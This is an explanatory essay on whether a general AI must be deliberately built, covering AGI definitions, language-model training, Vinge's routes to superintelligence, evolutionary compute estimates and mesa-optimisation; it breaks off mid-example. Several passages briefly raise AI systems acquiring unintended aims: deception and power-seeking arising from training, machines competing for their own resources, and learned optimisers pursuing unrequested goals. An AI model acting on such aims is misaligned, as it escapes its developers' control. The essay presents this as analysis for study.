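# Would a Thinking Machine Arise Only If People Built One, and What Would a General AI with All Human Knowledge Change?

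## The two questions and the terms they use

Artificial general intelligence, usually called AGI or general AI, is a computer system that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. Two common claims about it are that a thinking machine will not appear unless someone builds it, and that a general AI with all human knowledge would change everything.

The claims are independent, because how a machine came to exist does not determine what it can do afterwards, and evidence for one is seldom evidence for the other. Some writers accept both, and others only one. The mathematician I. J. Good, whose view fits both claims, wrote in the 1960s that people would probably build an "ultraintelligent machine", better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, and that it would be the last invention they need ever make. Vernor Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, quoted Good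 and expected effects at least as large, but he also thought that a computer network might become intelligent without anybody intending it. Weird Things' *looking for a ghost in the machine* (2009), a sceptical blog post, differs from Vinge on both points. It sees no way for a machine to become self-aware spontaneously, and expects a machine holding all human knowledge to be a useful research tool with little intelligence.

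### General AI and "everything people know"

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, defines AGI as a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects this and most rival definitions. It argues that human cognition is itself specialised, so a system that matches it would not be general, and that a better measure is how fast a system adapts to new tasks. This objection to the word "general" is fair, but it matters less for the two claims above because they compare machines with people.

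*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) makes the comparison measurable. It takes a well-educated adult as the standard and splits cognition into ten abilities, following a long-established theory of human intelligence testing. Each ability counts for 10% of the score. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. Both scored zero on storing new long-term memories.

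General knowledge is only one of the ten abilities, and Hendrycks and colleagues state that they do not mean the combined knowledge of all educated people. An AI could score 100% and still know far less than humanity does. An encyclopaedia holds more facts than any adult but cannot use them. The claim about effects therefore concerns a system that goes beyond AGI by combining general ability with everyone's knowledge, perhaps including tacit knowledge, the know-how that people cannot fully put into words.

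Weird Things argued that a machine that merged medicine, physics and other fields would know far more than any individual, but that experts from different fields already meet and make discoveries together, and that the machine "wouldn't be thinking on its own". The point about experts is still a good one, but the point about thinking is now much less convincing. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems that no one can answer by looking things up.

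People disagree about whether Astra is a general AI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he thought "we're there", and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker NVIDIA, said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments that come without instructions, and 99.9% when the testing software preserved Astra's reasoning from one step to the next. The benchmark's makers had already warned against treating a near-perfect score as proof of AGI.

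Part of the confusion comes from treating several scales as one. George Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026), separates breadth from level of ability. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Superintelligence is a stronger notion than AGI and means an AI far above people in virtually every field. Musser also quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who says many people now use "AGI" when they mean superintelligence or when they are asking whether the system is conscious.

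### Ability, aims and experience

A thinking entity, as distinct from a merely capable program, is a single system that reasons and pursues aims of its own. Whether it also has experiences is a separate question, since a system can reason, have its own aims, or have experiences without doing the other two.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would be capable but have no goals to pursue in the world. Its developers would train it to explain events and attach probabilities to its explanations. Such a system might know a great deal of science and still not be a thinking entity.

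Aims are harder to define. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, defines an intentional agent as something that acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires. He tests whether a machine is one by asking whether treating it as an agent explains its behaviour well. The test comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", the practice of attributing beliefs and desires to anything whose behaviour one can predict well by doing so. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a thermostat, whose behaviour one can predict correctly by saying that it finds the room too cold, without supposing that it has any inner life. List expects many people to find Dennett's version too dependent on the observer. List's own definition of an agent doesn't mention experience, so a machine could have aims in his sense without feeling anything.

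A system has experience, or is conscious, if there is something it is like to be that system, as the philosopher Thomas Nagel wrote in 1974. Sentience is narrower and covers only experience that feels good or bad. *Artificial Consciousness as Interface Representation* (2025) treats intelligence and experience as separate axes. Its extreme examples are brain tissue in a laboratory dish, which may be conscious but has no intelligence, and a superintelligent machine, which may have little or no consciousness.

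Caviola and Saad (2025), in their expert survey *Futures with Digital Minds*, defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience. This definition includes simulated brains as well as AI, but excludes any system without subjective experience, however impressive its other mental capacities. A system could therefore be a general AI without being a digital mind, or a digital mind without being generally intelligent.

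### How developers make a language model

Most arguments about origin now concern language models, which are neural networks that developers train to predict text and usually train further to answer questions and take actions. A neural network passes data through layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a strength, called a weight, and together the weights determine what the network does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) contrasts this with ordinary software, where programmers write the instructions by hand.

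Training begins with an enormous collection of text, much of it from the internet. In the first stage, pre-training, the network reads a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. If it gave probability *p* to the one that actually came next, the penalty is −log *p*, which is about 0.7 when *p* is one half and about 4.6 when *p* is one hundredth. An algorithm works out how each weight contributed to the penalty and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. Developers repeat this for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which continues text plausibly and has learned a great deal about the world, since knowing things helps to predict what people write.

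Post-training makes the base model useful. Developers may continue training on chosen examples, such as a large set of radiological images for a medical system. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an answer and receives a reward or a penalty. The reward may reflect human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, come from an automatic check of whether the answer is right.

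Reinforcement learning rewards a model for getting a result, by whatever method the network finds, whereas pre-training rewards it for matching what people wrote. Developers have used reinforcement learning to produce reasoning systems, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model that didn't write out steps answered "sugar cube" and defended that answer. A reasoning model considered a pencil and a candle before reaching the correct answer, a coffee bean.

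An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal. Developers build one by connecting a model to software that gives it memory and tools such as a web browser. The model reads the goal, chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists four capacities for an agent: perception, planning, memory and execution. The goal usually comes from a user. Whether any of the goals an agent pursues are its own is a separate question.

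### Designed, trained for, by-product or spontaneous

A mind is *designed* if people specify its parts and how they work. Symbolic AI, the dominant approach in the second half of the twentieth century, used this method, with explicit symbols and rules of logic. A chess program with hand-written rules for scoring each position is a small example. Nobody has made a general AI this way.

It is *trained for* if people deliberately train a system to have general intelligence without specifying its inner workings. GPT-6 Astra is an example, whether or not one thinks it has achieved general intelligence. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei borrows a colleague's phrase to say that such systems are "grown more than they are built". Developers at companies like his own, Anthropic, choose the basic architecture, the broad type of data and the training algorithm. The mechanisms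 that do the thinking form during training, and researchers have to look for them afterwards. When researchers traced how one model named the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found that an internal feature for Dallas activated one for Texas, which together with "capital" led to Austin. No programmer had written those steps.

A *by-product* is an ability or a mind that appears in a system people trained for another purpose. Early language models are the usual example. People trained them to predict text, and in 2023 Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig declared them general AI on the grounds that they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas argues that language is a special task because mastering it makes an unlimited range of others possible. Musser notes that people are different, because brain damage can take away someone's speech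 and leave their mathematics and chess intact.

A *spontaneous* mind would appear in machines or networks that nobody was training to be intelligent. The only examples are hypothetical, such as an internet that turned out to be thinking. Patchwork AGI is general ability that a network of narrower agents has together but no single agent has alone. It falls between by-product and spontaneous, because people trained each agent but nobody trained the network as a whole.

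Most disputes about the origin of thinking machines depend on which of these cases count as "deliberate". Two people can agree on every fact about how a model came to exist and still disagree about whether anyone built a thinking machine on purpose. Weird Things calls for functional requirements and describes trillions of lines of code that would take a century or more to write. If building a mind on purpose means that, then any general AI that comes out of training refutes the claim that someone must build it. If "deliberate" means that somebody wanted a general mind, Astra fits the claim, but whether the early language model does depends on what its developers were hoping for. On the loosest reading, people only have to have made the hardware and run the training. Everything short of a spontaneous mind then counts as deliberate, which makes the claim hard to refute but means it rules out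 very little.

Developers can also intend one property and get another. Amodei thinks the nature of training makes it possible for AI systems to develop, on their own, an ability to deceive people and an inclination to seek power. Those would be by-product aims, even though developers trained the system for its abilities. Caviola and Saad's survey applies the distinction to experience, asking what share of digital minds humans will create with the intention of creating digital minds. By that measure, a company that set out to make a general AI and made a conscious one without meaning to would have created a digital mind unintentionally.

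### Vinge's four routes

Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, presented his essay at a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center co-sponsored in March 1993. It puts planned and unplanned origins on one list. Intelligence greater than human, he wrote, might come about in four ways:

- people develop computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks, together with their users, "wake up" as a superhumanly intelligent entity;
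- links between computers and people become so close that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent;
- biologists find ways to improve the human intellect.

He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

Arthur C. Clarke's story "Dial F for Frankenstein" and Robert J. Sawyer's novel *Wake* (2009), in which an intelligence emerges on the World Wide Web, popularised the idea of a network that becomes conscious. Vinge's version is less dramatic because it includes the users. He described the internet as a combined tool of machines and people that already contained millions of human intelligences, and he thought most of the people improving it did not recognise what they were contributing to. Such a network is more like a very effective organisation than a conscious machine.

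He also thought that researchers who set out to build a mind might be surprised when they succeeded, having only adjusted the parameters of a model whose predecessors were all "catatonic". In the terms above, they would be training for a mind without knowing which run would produce one.

Vinge based the dates on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He reported that most participants at a 1992 workshop thought machines were ten to forty years from matching the brain's raw computing power. A minority suspected that single neurons do far more than people assume, which could leave computers short by a factor of ten billion. Hardware trends bear on whether enough computing power will exist, but they do not explain how a network would become a mind, and Vinge offered no mechanism. He did say that if the prediction failed, engineers would prove unable to automate the design of better hardware,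 progress would level off in the early 2000s, and nothing would ever wake up. Without that automation, there could be no intelligence explosion, the feedback loop Good had described in which machines design ever better machines.

Vinge argued that every advance in automation brings such a large economic or military advantage that a government that forbids the work only ensures that someone else does it first. He wrote, "We are the initiators", and compared the process to an avalanche, which a small push can start.

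## Arguments that a thinking machine must be built on purpose

Vinge allowed that people might create a thinking machine without knowing which step would produce it. Other writers deny this, or give reasons that lead others to deny it. Of their six most important arguments, some concern ability, some concern aims and one concerns experience, so a reader could accept one of them and still expect a machine to become very capable by accident.

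### A machine does only what people order it to do

In 1843 the mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. To head off exaggerated ideas about the engine, she wrote that it could not originate anything: "It can do whatever we know how to order it to perform." Later writers turned the remark into an argument that a thinking machine can only arise by design. They argued that a computer carries out only the operations its programmers specify, and that nobody can specify what they do not know how to describe. A computer will therefore think only if people first work out how thinking is done and write it down.

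Lovelace's own claim was narrower. She knew that the engine could produce results nobody had in advance, as long as people knew the series of operations. For example, astronomers had calculated about 295 coefficients for the Moon's motion, but their figures agreed exactly on only 101. She expected the engine to remove such errors.

The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, gave two replies to Lovelace. The first was that machines often surprised him, mainly because he had not worked out what his own instructions implied. The second was a small program he had put on the Manchester computer, using 1,000 units of storage, that answered any sixteen-figure number with another. He defied anyone to predict its next answer from the earlier ones. But Lovelace could have accepted both points, since Turing knew every operation in the program.

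His other reply, about learning, weakens the argument more. Turing estimated that sixty programmers might write an adult mind by hand in fifty years if they never threw anything away. As a quicker method, he proposed writing a program that simulated a child's mind and then educating it. The experimenter would teach one "child machine", see how well it learned, alter it and try again. Turing compared the machine's structure to heredity, the alterations to mutations and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. Rewards would make the machine more likely to repeat what it had just done, and punishments less likely. Because these signals carry little information, he also wanted the teacher to be able to give instructions in a language. The teacher would often be "very largely ignorant" of what was going on inside the pupil.

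People still write the rule by which the machine learns, so in that sense it is still following orders. But an order to keep adjusting until the teacher is satisfied does not contain the skill that results. Even programs that did not learn had weakened the link between instruction and result. Minsky (1982), in *Why People Think Computers Can't*, described the General Problem Solver of the late 1950s, whose rules specified which method to try on each kind of difference between its current state and its goal. Its programmers did not have to anticipate when a rule would apply or which method would work. Modern networks have gone much further, since nobody wrote the steps that lead a language model from Dallas to Austin.

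Lovelace's argument therefore does not rule out minds produced by training, whether people intended them or not. Its remaining point, that somebody has to start the learning, counts only against a mind that arises spontaneously.

### Minds are too intricate to appear by adding resources

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), began in 2000 intending to build a general AI. In its early years it denied that adding enough data or computing power would by itself produce general intelligence. It also denied that the complex features of the human mind are all "emergent".

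Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002) describes intelligence as a "supersystem" of specialised parts that depend on one another, as a body depends on its heart. Such systems do not come together by luck. Suppose a working eye needs five independent genes, for the retina, lens, cornea, iris and optic nerve, and each is present in one individual in five. Only one individual in 3,125 would then have a complete eye. Evolution has no foresight, so it can build such a system only if the earlier parts are useful for other reasons before the later ones arrive. A human designer can plan ahead and add several parts at once.

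Yudkowsky concluded that anyone who wants to build a general AI has to work out which parts it needs and how they fit together. He blamed much of AI's failure on "physics envy", the hope that one simple principle would yield everything. MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* later described a less strict version of this approach, in which researchers use neural networks or evolutionary algorithms to make dozens of separate components and then combine them.

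Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *The Futility of Emergence* criticizes the use of the word "emergence." It accepts that gravity arises from the curvature of spacetime, because a detailed model supports that claim. No such model supports the claim that "intelligence is an emergent phenomenon," and deleting the word "emergent" from it would not change what one expects to observe.

The computer designer Danny Hillis (1988) took the emergent view more seriously than most. He asked what one would need to know to construct an emergent intelligence, and how experiments could supply that knowledge. He could most easily imagine a system in which symbolic thought was the emergent property, but he illustrated this with a parable about human evolution that he told readers to take as a story rather than a theory. Yudkowsky's complaint applies to the parable, because many other stories would also fit the evidence.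 But calling a mind "emergent" does rule out that someone deliberately put each feature there, so the word can correctly describe where a mind came from even if it is a poor explanation of how the mind works.

Developers then did roughly what the Institute had said would not work. They kept the basic plan of the network much the same, added data and computing power, and got language models with broad abilities. Yudkowsky, who in 2002 had thought that people would have to understand a mind to make one, said in a 2023 interview that GPT-4 had gone further than he thought this method would, and that his intuition had been wrong. By 2025 he was warning that people were making minds without understanding them. He and his colleague Nate Soares wrote that modern AIs are grown rather than carefully engineered, in a book whose online supplement includes *Grown, Not Crafted*.

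Yudkowsky may still have been right that minds are intricate, but he was wrong to think that a designer had to put the intricacy there. He came close to seeing the alternative in 2002, when he wrote that neural networks can learn any problem that can be solved by gradual improvement, given enough computing power. He called this "generic" intelligence and thought it was different from general intelligence. But predicting text of every kind turned out to be such a problem, and it requires a very wide range of skills.

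More data and chips helped only because a training algorithm used them to reduce a measured error. No such algorithm acts on the internet as a whole, and an internet with ten times as many computers would have none either. The calculation about the eye still applies there. Scaling has refuted the argument against by-products but barely weakened the argument against a spontaneous mind.

### Only evolved or living things have purposes of their own

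In *The Values Of Artificial Intelligence* (Edge, 2015), the writer S. Abbas Raza accepted that machines might become very capable, and perhaps even write beautiful poetry, but he doubted that they would develop aims of their own. He considered two ways to make an AI. If people write separate programs for separate mental tasks and join them together, they also choose what the machine will "want", and they can stop it from changing its basic instructions. If they copy the brain instead, they may copy its emotional centres too, but those centres evolved to serve a human body, and a machine would need different things to survive. To acquire its own desires, it would have to go through a long period of reproduction, variation and natural selection. Raza thought nobody would put an AI through that, so its purposes would always be ours.

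Several other respondents to the same Edge question largely agreed. Pagel (2015), in *Machines That Can Think Will Do More Good Than Harm*, wrote that self-interest belongs to things that want to stay alive or reproduce, and that computers do not mind being switched off. The historian of ideas Noga Arikha (2015), in *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?*, doubted that anyone could replicate an embodied, emotional being, and expected machines to keep evolving "according to our needs".

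The biologist Johannes Jaeger bases the distinction between agents and programs on life rather than evolution. In *Artificial Intelligence Is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2024), he argues that an organism constantly makes and repairs its own parts, and that its goals come from the need to keep doing so. It must also work out which features of its surroundings matter to it. An algorithm, in his account, receives its goals from outside and works on problems that somebody has already defined. On this view, a program could imitate an agent very well without being one.

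One could accept Raza's premise and reply that machines could evolve. The psychologists Jessica Tracy and Kristin Laurin, also writing for Edge, imagined machines that control their own electricity and bandwidth and are responsible for their own survival. Machines with a goal of increasing their own efficiency would last, and that goal would play the part that reproduction plays for genes. They would compete for resources, and the ones that could form alliances would do best. *The Selfish Machine* argues that selection would become truly Darwinian only if AIs reproduced without human supervision. While people choose which AIs to keep and copy, they can select for docility, as animal breeders do, and even a ruthless market need not favour selfish machines.

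If Raza is right about where purposes come from, deliberate construction only passes on the builders' purposes, and a machine with purposes of its own would have to come from a process nobody controlled. His argument therefore does not support the claim that a thinking entity must be built on purpose.

The other way is to deny that builders can choose the aims. Raza was thinking of hand-written programs, in which a basic instruction is a line of code that someone can lock. A trained network has no such line, so training can give it aims that nobody chose, such as the power-seeking that worries Amodei.

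An aim of that kind could be the machine's own by List's test, because treating the machine as an agent might explain its behaviour best. Jaeger's test rules this out, because the network does nothing to keep itself in existence. Noema's *The Prospect of 'More Than Human' Intelligence* reports the view that life is itself computational, because it depends on growth, healing and reproduction, which require computation. If so, living things and machines would be less different, but Jaeger could accept this and still say that present machines lack aims, because a data centre does not grow or heal.

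Neither Raza nor Jaeger gives a reason to think general ability needs a designer. Their arguments are only about a machine's aims, and they apply as much to designed and trained machines as to machines that arise as by-products.

### General ability does not need a single agent

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, wrote *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He noted that AI developers make systems that provide particular services, such as translating a text or designing a component, and that they increasingly automate the work of developing such systems. If this continues until one service can create new services on request, the whole collection could do anything a general AI could do, although no single system in it would have wide-ranging aims. Drexler did not rule out a unified agent, but he argued that nobody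 needs one to get the benefits, so making one would be a choice.

If so, people could have AI with general abilities without ever meeting a thinking entity. However good the services became, somebody would still have to assemble a unified agent and give it a goal.

The independent writer Gwern Branwen had already published the main reply in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). An AI that only gives advice has to wait for a person to read it and act, which is slow and expensive, so a competitor that lets its AI act will usually win. Branwen also argued that agents become more intelligent than tools. Learning involves many decisions, such as which data to look at, which experiment to run and how long to think. A system that learns to make these decisions well will improve faster than one that waits for people. Companies now sell agents in large numbers, as Branwen expected.

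But this reply supports part of Drexler's point. If users want agents and companies build them to meet the demand, then people are making agents on purpose. Branwen's argument shows that people would find it hard not to build agents, but not that agents would arise without anybody choosing to build them.

Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, an opinion piece, puts more weight on deliberate design. It accepts that developers grow language models through training but argues that the parts of an agent that set goals, plan and act are traditional code, which people write and can inspect. This describes current agents poorly. The trained model chooses the actions, and developers use reinforcement learning to improve its choices, so the planning also comes from training. A network might even learn to search for ways to reach a goal that nobody gave it, which researchers call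 learned optimisation. The agent would then be a by-product of training.

Drexler's argument is strongest against the idea that an agent could arise spontaneously, because connecting many services does not give them a common aim. The argument does not rule out patchwork AGI, in which general ability is spread across those services.

### Learning a human-like mind from data is intractable

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and colleagues imagined an engineer with perfect data about human behaviour and access to any learning method, including methods nobody has invented yet. According to their theorem, even this engineer could not produce human-like behaviour in a feasible amount of time.

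Let *s* be a situation, *B* the set of all possible behaviours, and *B*ₛ the behaviours that would count as human-like in *s*. A machine that acted at random would behave acceptably with probability |*B*ₛ|/|*B*|. The engineer's method has to study examples and find a program *A*, no longer than a given limit, such that

P(*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ) ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε.

The engineer only has to do better than chance by a margin ε, which may be very small. The margin can shrink as *n*, the length of the description of the situation, grows, but no faster than one divided by some polynomial in *n*. The method must also finish in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*.

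The proof connects this task to one that computer scientists already have reason to think is hard. In that task, someone receives examples from an unknown source and must say whether some short program predicts the source perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than chance. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. Work by Shuichi Hirahara in 2022 implies that a fast method for this task, even one that used random choices, would give fast methods for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP have no fast method.

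If the engineer did have a fast learning method, one could run it on examples from the unknown source and test the resulting program on fresh ones. If the program beat chance, a short program that predicts the source perfectly must exist, because the promise rules out anything between perfect prediction and chance. If it did no better than chance, no such perfect program exists, since the method would otherwise have found a program that beats chance. The learning method would solve the hard task quickly, so if the hard task has no fast solution, the engineer's method cannot exist.

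Each step of the proof follows, but the learner in it has to cope with any source of examples. The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy objected to this in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning Is Intractable* (2024). The hard cases come from artificial sources, and van Rooij and colleagues assume without justification that human behaviour could be equally hard to learn. Human behaviour is one particular source, with a lot of structure. It may well be impossible to learn the rule of Turing's little program in Manchester from its replies, but it does not follow that French cannot be learned from examples.

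Guerzhoy thinks the proof will be hard to repair. A repair would need a definition of "human-like" exact enough to reason about, and it would have to account for real learning systems finding some patterns far more easily than others.

The theorem's low standard is another problem, because language models already respond as a person might in a large share of ordinary situations, which is far better than chance. Van Rooij and colleagues regard present systems as "decoys" that do not capture human cognition, and they could also reply that the theorem describes how the difficulty grows as situations become more complex. This reply is consistent, but a result about how difficulty grows does not rule out any machine of a particular size.

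If the theorem did apply to human behaviour, it would be the most damaging of the six arguments against a thinking machine arising as a by-product. It would count equally against companies' attempts to train a general AI on purpose, because both routes rely on learning from data. Only minds designed rather than trained would be unaffected, and nobody has made a general AI that way despite long efforts such as Cyc, a hand-written store of common sense.

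### Consciousness does not come along with intelligence

The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues in *Conscious Artificial Intelligence and Biological Naturalism* (2025) that people expect conscious AI partly because intelligence and consciousness occur together in humans. More intelligence would bring experience only if the right kind of computation were enough to produce it, and Seth thinks people assume this too easily. The basic job of an animal's brain is to keep a body alive, and he suspects that experience depends on this and perhaps on metabolism itself. If so, language models will not become conscious merely by becoming more capable.

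In another 2015 essay for Edge, the psychologist June Gruber and the philosopher Raul Saucedo cited research suggesting that a single process underlies both the thoughts and the feelings that rush through a hiker who meets a mountain lion. They argued that what computers do resembles only part of that process. They saw no good evidence of a machine that had the whole of it, but they did not claim that one never could.

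Functionalists reply that a mental state is whatever plays the right role in a system, regardless of what the system is made of. The philosopher David Chalmers supported a similar view in 1995 with a thought experiment in which surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with chips that respond to every signal exactly as the neurons did. The person still behaves the same way and reports the same experiences. If the experiences were fading, the person would be thinking clearly but be completely wrong about what they felt. Chalmers found that implausible and concluded that the experiences would remain.

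Seth does not accept that a chip could do everything a neuron does, because neurons do much more than pass signals and a part that did all of it might have to be alive. Functionalists can answer that the chip only has to copy the activities that matter to the mind. Nobody yet knows which activities those are, so the thought experiment cannot settle the dispute.

Minsky tried to lower the standard machines must meet. He thought that people are only slightly self-aware, and that most of what consciousness tells them about their own minds is "made up". If so, a machine that formed theories about how it worked, good or bad, would not be so different from people. This is a good reply to the claim that machines cannot know themselves. It is a weaker reply to Seth, who doubts that machines are aware of sights and sounds, because Minsky did not deny that people have this kind of awareness.

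None of this limits what a machine can do. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) set consciousness aside because an AI does not need it to match human abilities, so doubting that such an AI would be conscious is no reason to doubt that people can build it. If Seth is right, training a machine for ability will not also make it conscious, and anyone who wanted a conscious machine would probably have to make something much more like a living thing. If the functionalists are right, a company could create a conscious one without meaning to.

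### How the arguments bear on unplanned minds

Once the replies are taken into account, the six arguments count for much more against a spontaneous mind than against a by-product.

| Argument | Against a spontaneous mind | Against a by-product |
|---|---|---|
| Machines only follow orders | Yes, because nobody has started any learning | No |
| Minds are too intricate | Yes, because nothing builds up the parts | No |
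| Purposes need evolution or life | Yes, unless machines reproduce unsupervised or maintain themselves | For aims only, and only on a strict definition of an aim |
| Ability can come as separate services | Yes, for a unified agent | Weakly, since training can also produce planning |
| Learning from data is intractable | Only indirectly | Yes, if human behaviour is as hard to learn as the proof assumes |
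| Consciousness is separate from intelligence | Yes, for experience | Yes, for experience, if functionalism is false |

A mind that arose as a by-product would differ from a spontaneous one because it would come from training. Training changes a system many times and keeps the changes that improve a score, which can build complicated things that nobody designed. A spontaneous mind would need a substitute for training, and the only one that any of these writers offers is unsupervised competition among machines that control their own resources.

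## Theories of how general intelligence could arise without being the aim

Evolution produced general intelligence in animals without anyone intending it. Most theories of how a machine might come to think without anyone planning it draw on that history. They differ over whether reproduction, a training algorithm or a market of AI agents would do the selecting. The boldest theory involves no selection and holds that the connections of a very large network would be enough.

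### What evolution did and what a repeat would cost

Evolution works without a plan. Animals vary, their offspring inherit some of the differences, and some differences help an animal leave more offspring. A slightly better memory spreads through a population if its benefits outweigh the extra food and slower growth it requires. Over several hundred million years, this process turned nervous systems of a few neurons into the human brain.

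*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) examines two arguments based on the evolution of human intelligence. One is that a problem solved by a blind process cannot be extremely hard, so engineers will probably solve it too. The other is that engineers could rerun evolution on fast enough computers and get a similar result. Both assume that human-level intelligence was not extraordinarily hard to evolve, which is less certain than it looks. Such intelligence might evolve on most planets that have life, or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. In either case, every species able to ask the question will find that intelligence evolved on its own planet, so the existence of people cannot by itself show which is right.

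Philosophers have two main rules for such cases, and they give different answers. Shulman and Bostrom explain them with a fair coin. If it lands heads, God creates ten people in numbered rooms, and if it lands tails, a thousand. A woman who knows this finds that she is in room 7. Under the self-sampling assumption, she should reason as if she had been picked at random from everyone who exists. A room number of ten or less was certain under heads and had a 1% chance under tails, so she should think heads 100 times as likely as tails. Under the self-indication assumption, she should also count her own existence as evidence for tails, by a factor of 100, because tails creates more people. The two factors cancel, so heads and tails are equally likely.

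The self-indication assumption implies that intelligence almost certainly evolves fairly easily, nearly regardless of what biologists find. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that some people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion from so little evidence. Anyone who accepts only the self-sampling assumption has to look at the biological record to judge how easily intelligence evolves.

Abilities that evolved more than once are useful evidence of how easily intelligence evolves, because people could not exist to study the question unless their own line had succeeded, however unlikely that was. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like animal with a very simple nervous system. Octopuses developed memory and tool use independently, and crows and elephants also became clever independently. So the development from simple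 nervous systems to clever animals was probably not a fluke. The nervous system might have been a fluke, since it evolved only once, and so might the last step to human-level thought.

The timing of human evolution also makes it unlikely that intelligence required a long series of very improbable steps, although it may have required a few. A step is hard if it would normally take longer than the whole period in which Earth can support life. If intelligence requires *n* such steps in order, most planets never produce it. Among those that do, the share that finish within a fraction *f* of the available time is about *f*ⁿ. People appeared after roughly four fifths of Earth's habitable period. With seven hard steps, about 21% (0.8⁷) of the planets that produce intelligence would do so that early, but with a hundred, only about one in five billion would.

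Even if intelligence was not hard to evolve, rerunning evolution would take an enormous amount of computing. Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made the best-known estimate in 2020. She assumed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any moment over about 10¹⁶ seconds, and that the average animal's nervous system performed about 10⁴ operations per second, like a tiny worm's. Multiplying the three numbers gives 10⁴¹ operations.

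The largest known training run, for Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing in AI. Cotra's figure is 200 trillion times larger. *Model Size Scaling in 2023–2031* (Vladimir Nesov, 2026) gives a higher estimate of 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations for the biggest models of 2026, but Cotra's figure is still about 80 trillion times larger than that. Epoch AI finds that the computing used in training has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, closing the 200-trillion-fold gap would take a little over twenty years, but such growth can't be counted on to last that long.

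The estimate is very uncertain. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2024) collects the main criticisms. Cotra counted only nervous systems and left out the animals' environment. Simulating the whole Earth molecule by molecule would raise the total to about 10⁶⁰, and allowing for the possibility that Earth was lucky could multiply Cotra's figure by up to a million. Ahuja and Schmidt used the energy Earth receives from the Sun to calculate an upper bound of about 2 × 10⁴⁰, slightly below Cotra's figure.

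Engineers could evolve intelligence with less computation than nature needed, because much of natural selection acted on things like immune systems and often did not favor intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom thought this might reduce the computation by a factor of 10⁵, 10¹⁰ or even 10²⁵. But most of that reduction would come from testing programs for intelligence and keeping the best ones, which would be training for a mind on purpose. Programs that evolved with nobody steering them would not get that reduction. Artificial-life experiments, which run evolution on a small scale inside a computer, use far fewer than 10⁴¹ operations.

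Language models acquired broad abilities with far less computing than simulating evolution would seem to require, partly because their training algorithm calculates which way to adjust each weight, whereas mutations arise regardless of whether they help. The models also learn from text written by people, so they start with much of what evolution and human culture have already produced. Evolution shows that a process without intentions can produce a mind, but repeating it from scratch in a computer seems to require an enormous amount of computing.

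### Learned optimisation: a planner nobody asked for

Training is a form of selection that needs far fewer resources, and it can select for something the developers never requested. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call a system an optimiser if it searches through possible actions or plans for those that score well on a goal represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. A typical image classifier isn't one either, because the training algorithm searched for good weights and the finished network just applies them. But the algorithm keeps whatever works, and sometimes a network that does its own searching may work best. Hubinger and colleagues call this mesa-optimisation, using *mesa* as the opposite of *meta*.

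Suppose a company trains a robot to get out of mazes and rewards it only for reaching the exit. Measure the effort of finding a good route in bits, where each bit rules out half the remaining options, so that ten bits pick one route from about a thousand. The training run has 1,000 bits to spend. It can spend them on habits, such as "turn left at the second junction", but every maze needs different habits, so it has to divide the bits among all the mazes. It can also build a search routine that works in any maze. Let each bit of search ability cost 100 bits of training. If there are *N* mazes and the robot learns to do *x* bits of searching for itself, the effort that goes into each maze is

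(1,000 − 100*x*)/*N* + *x*.

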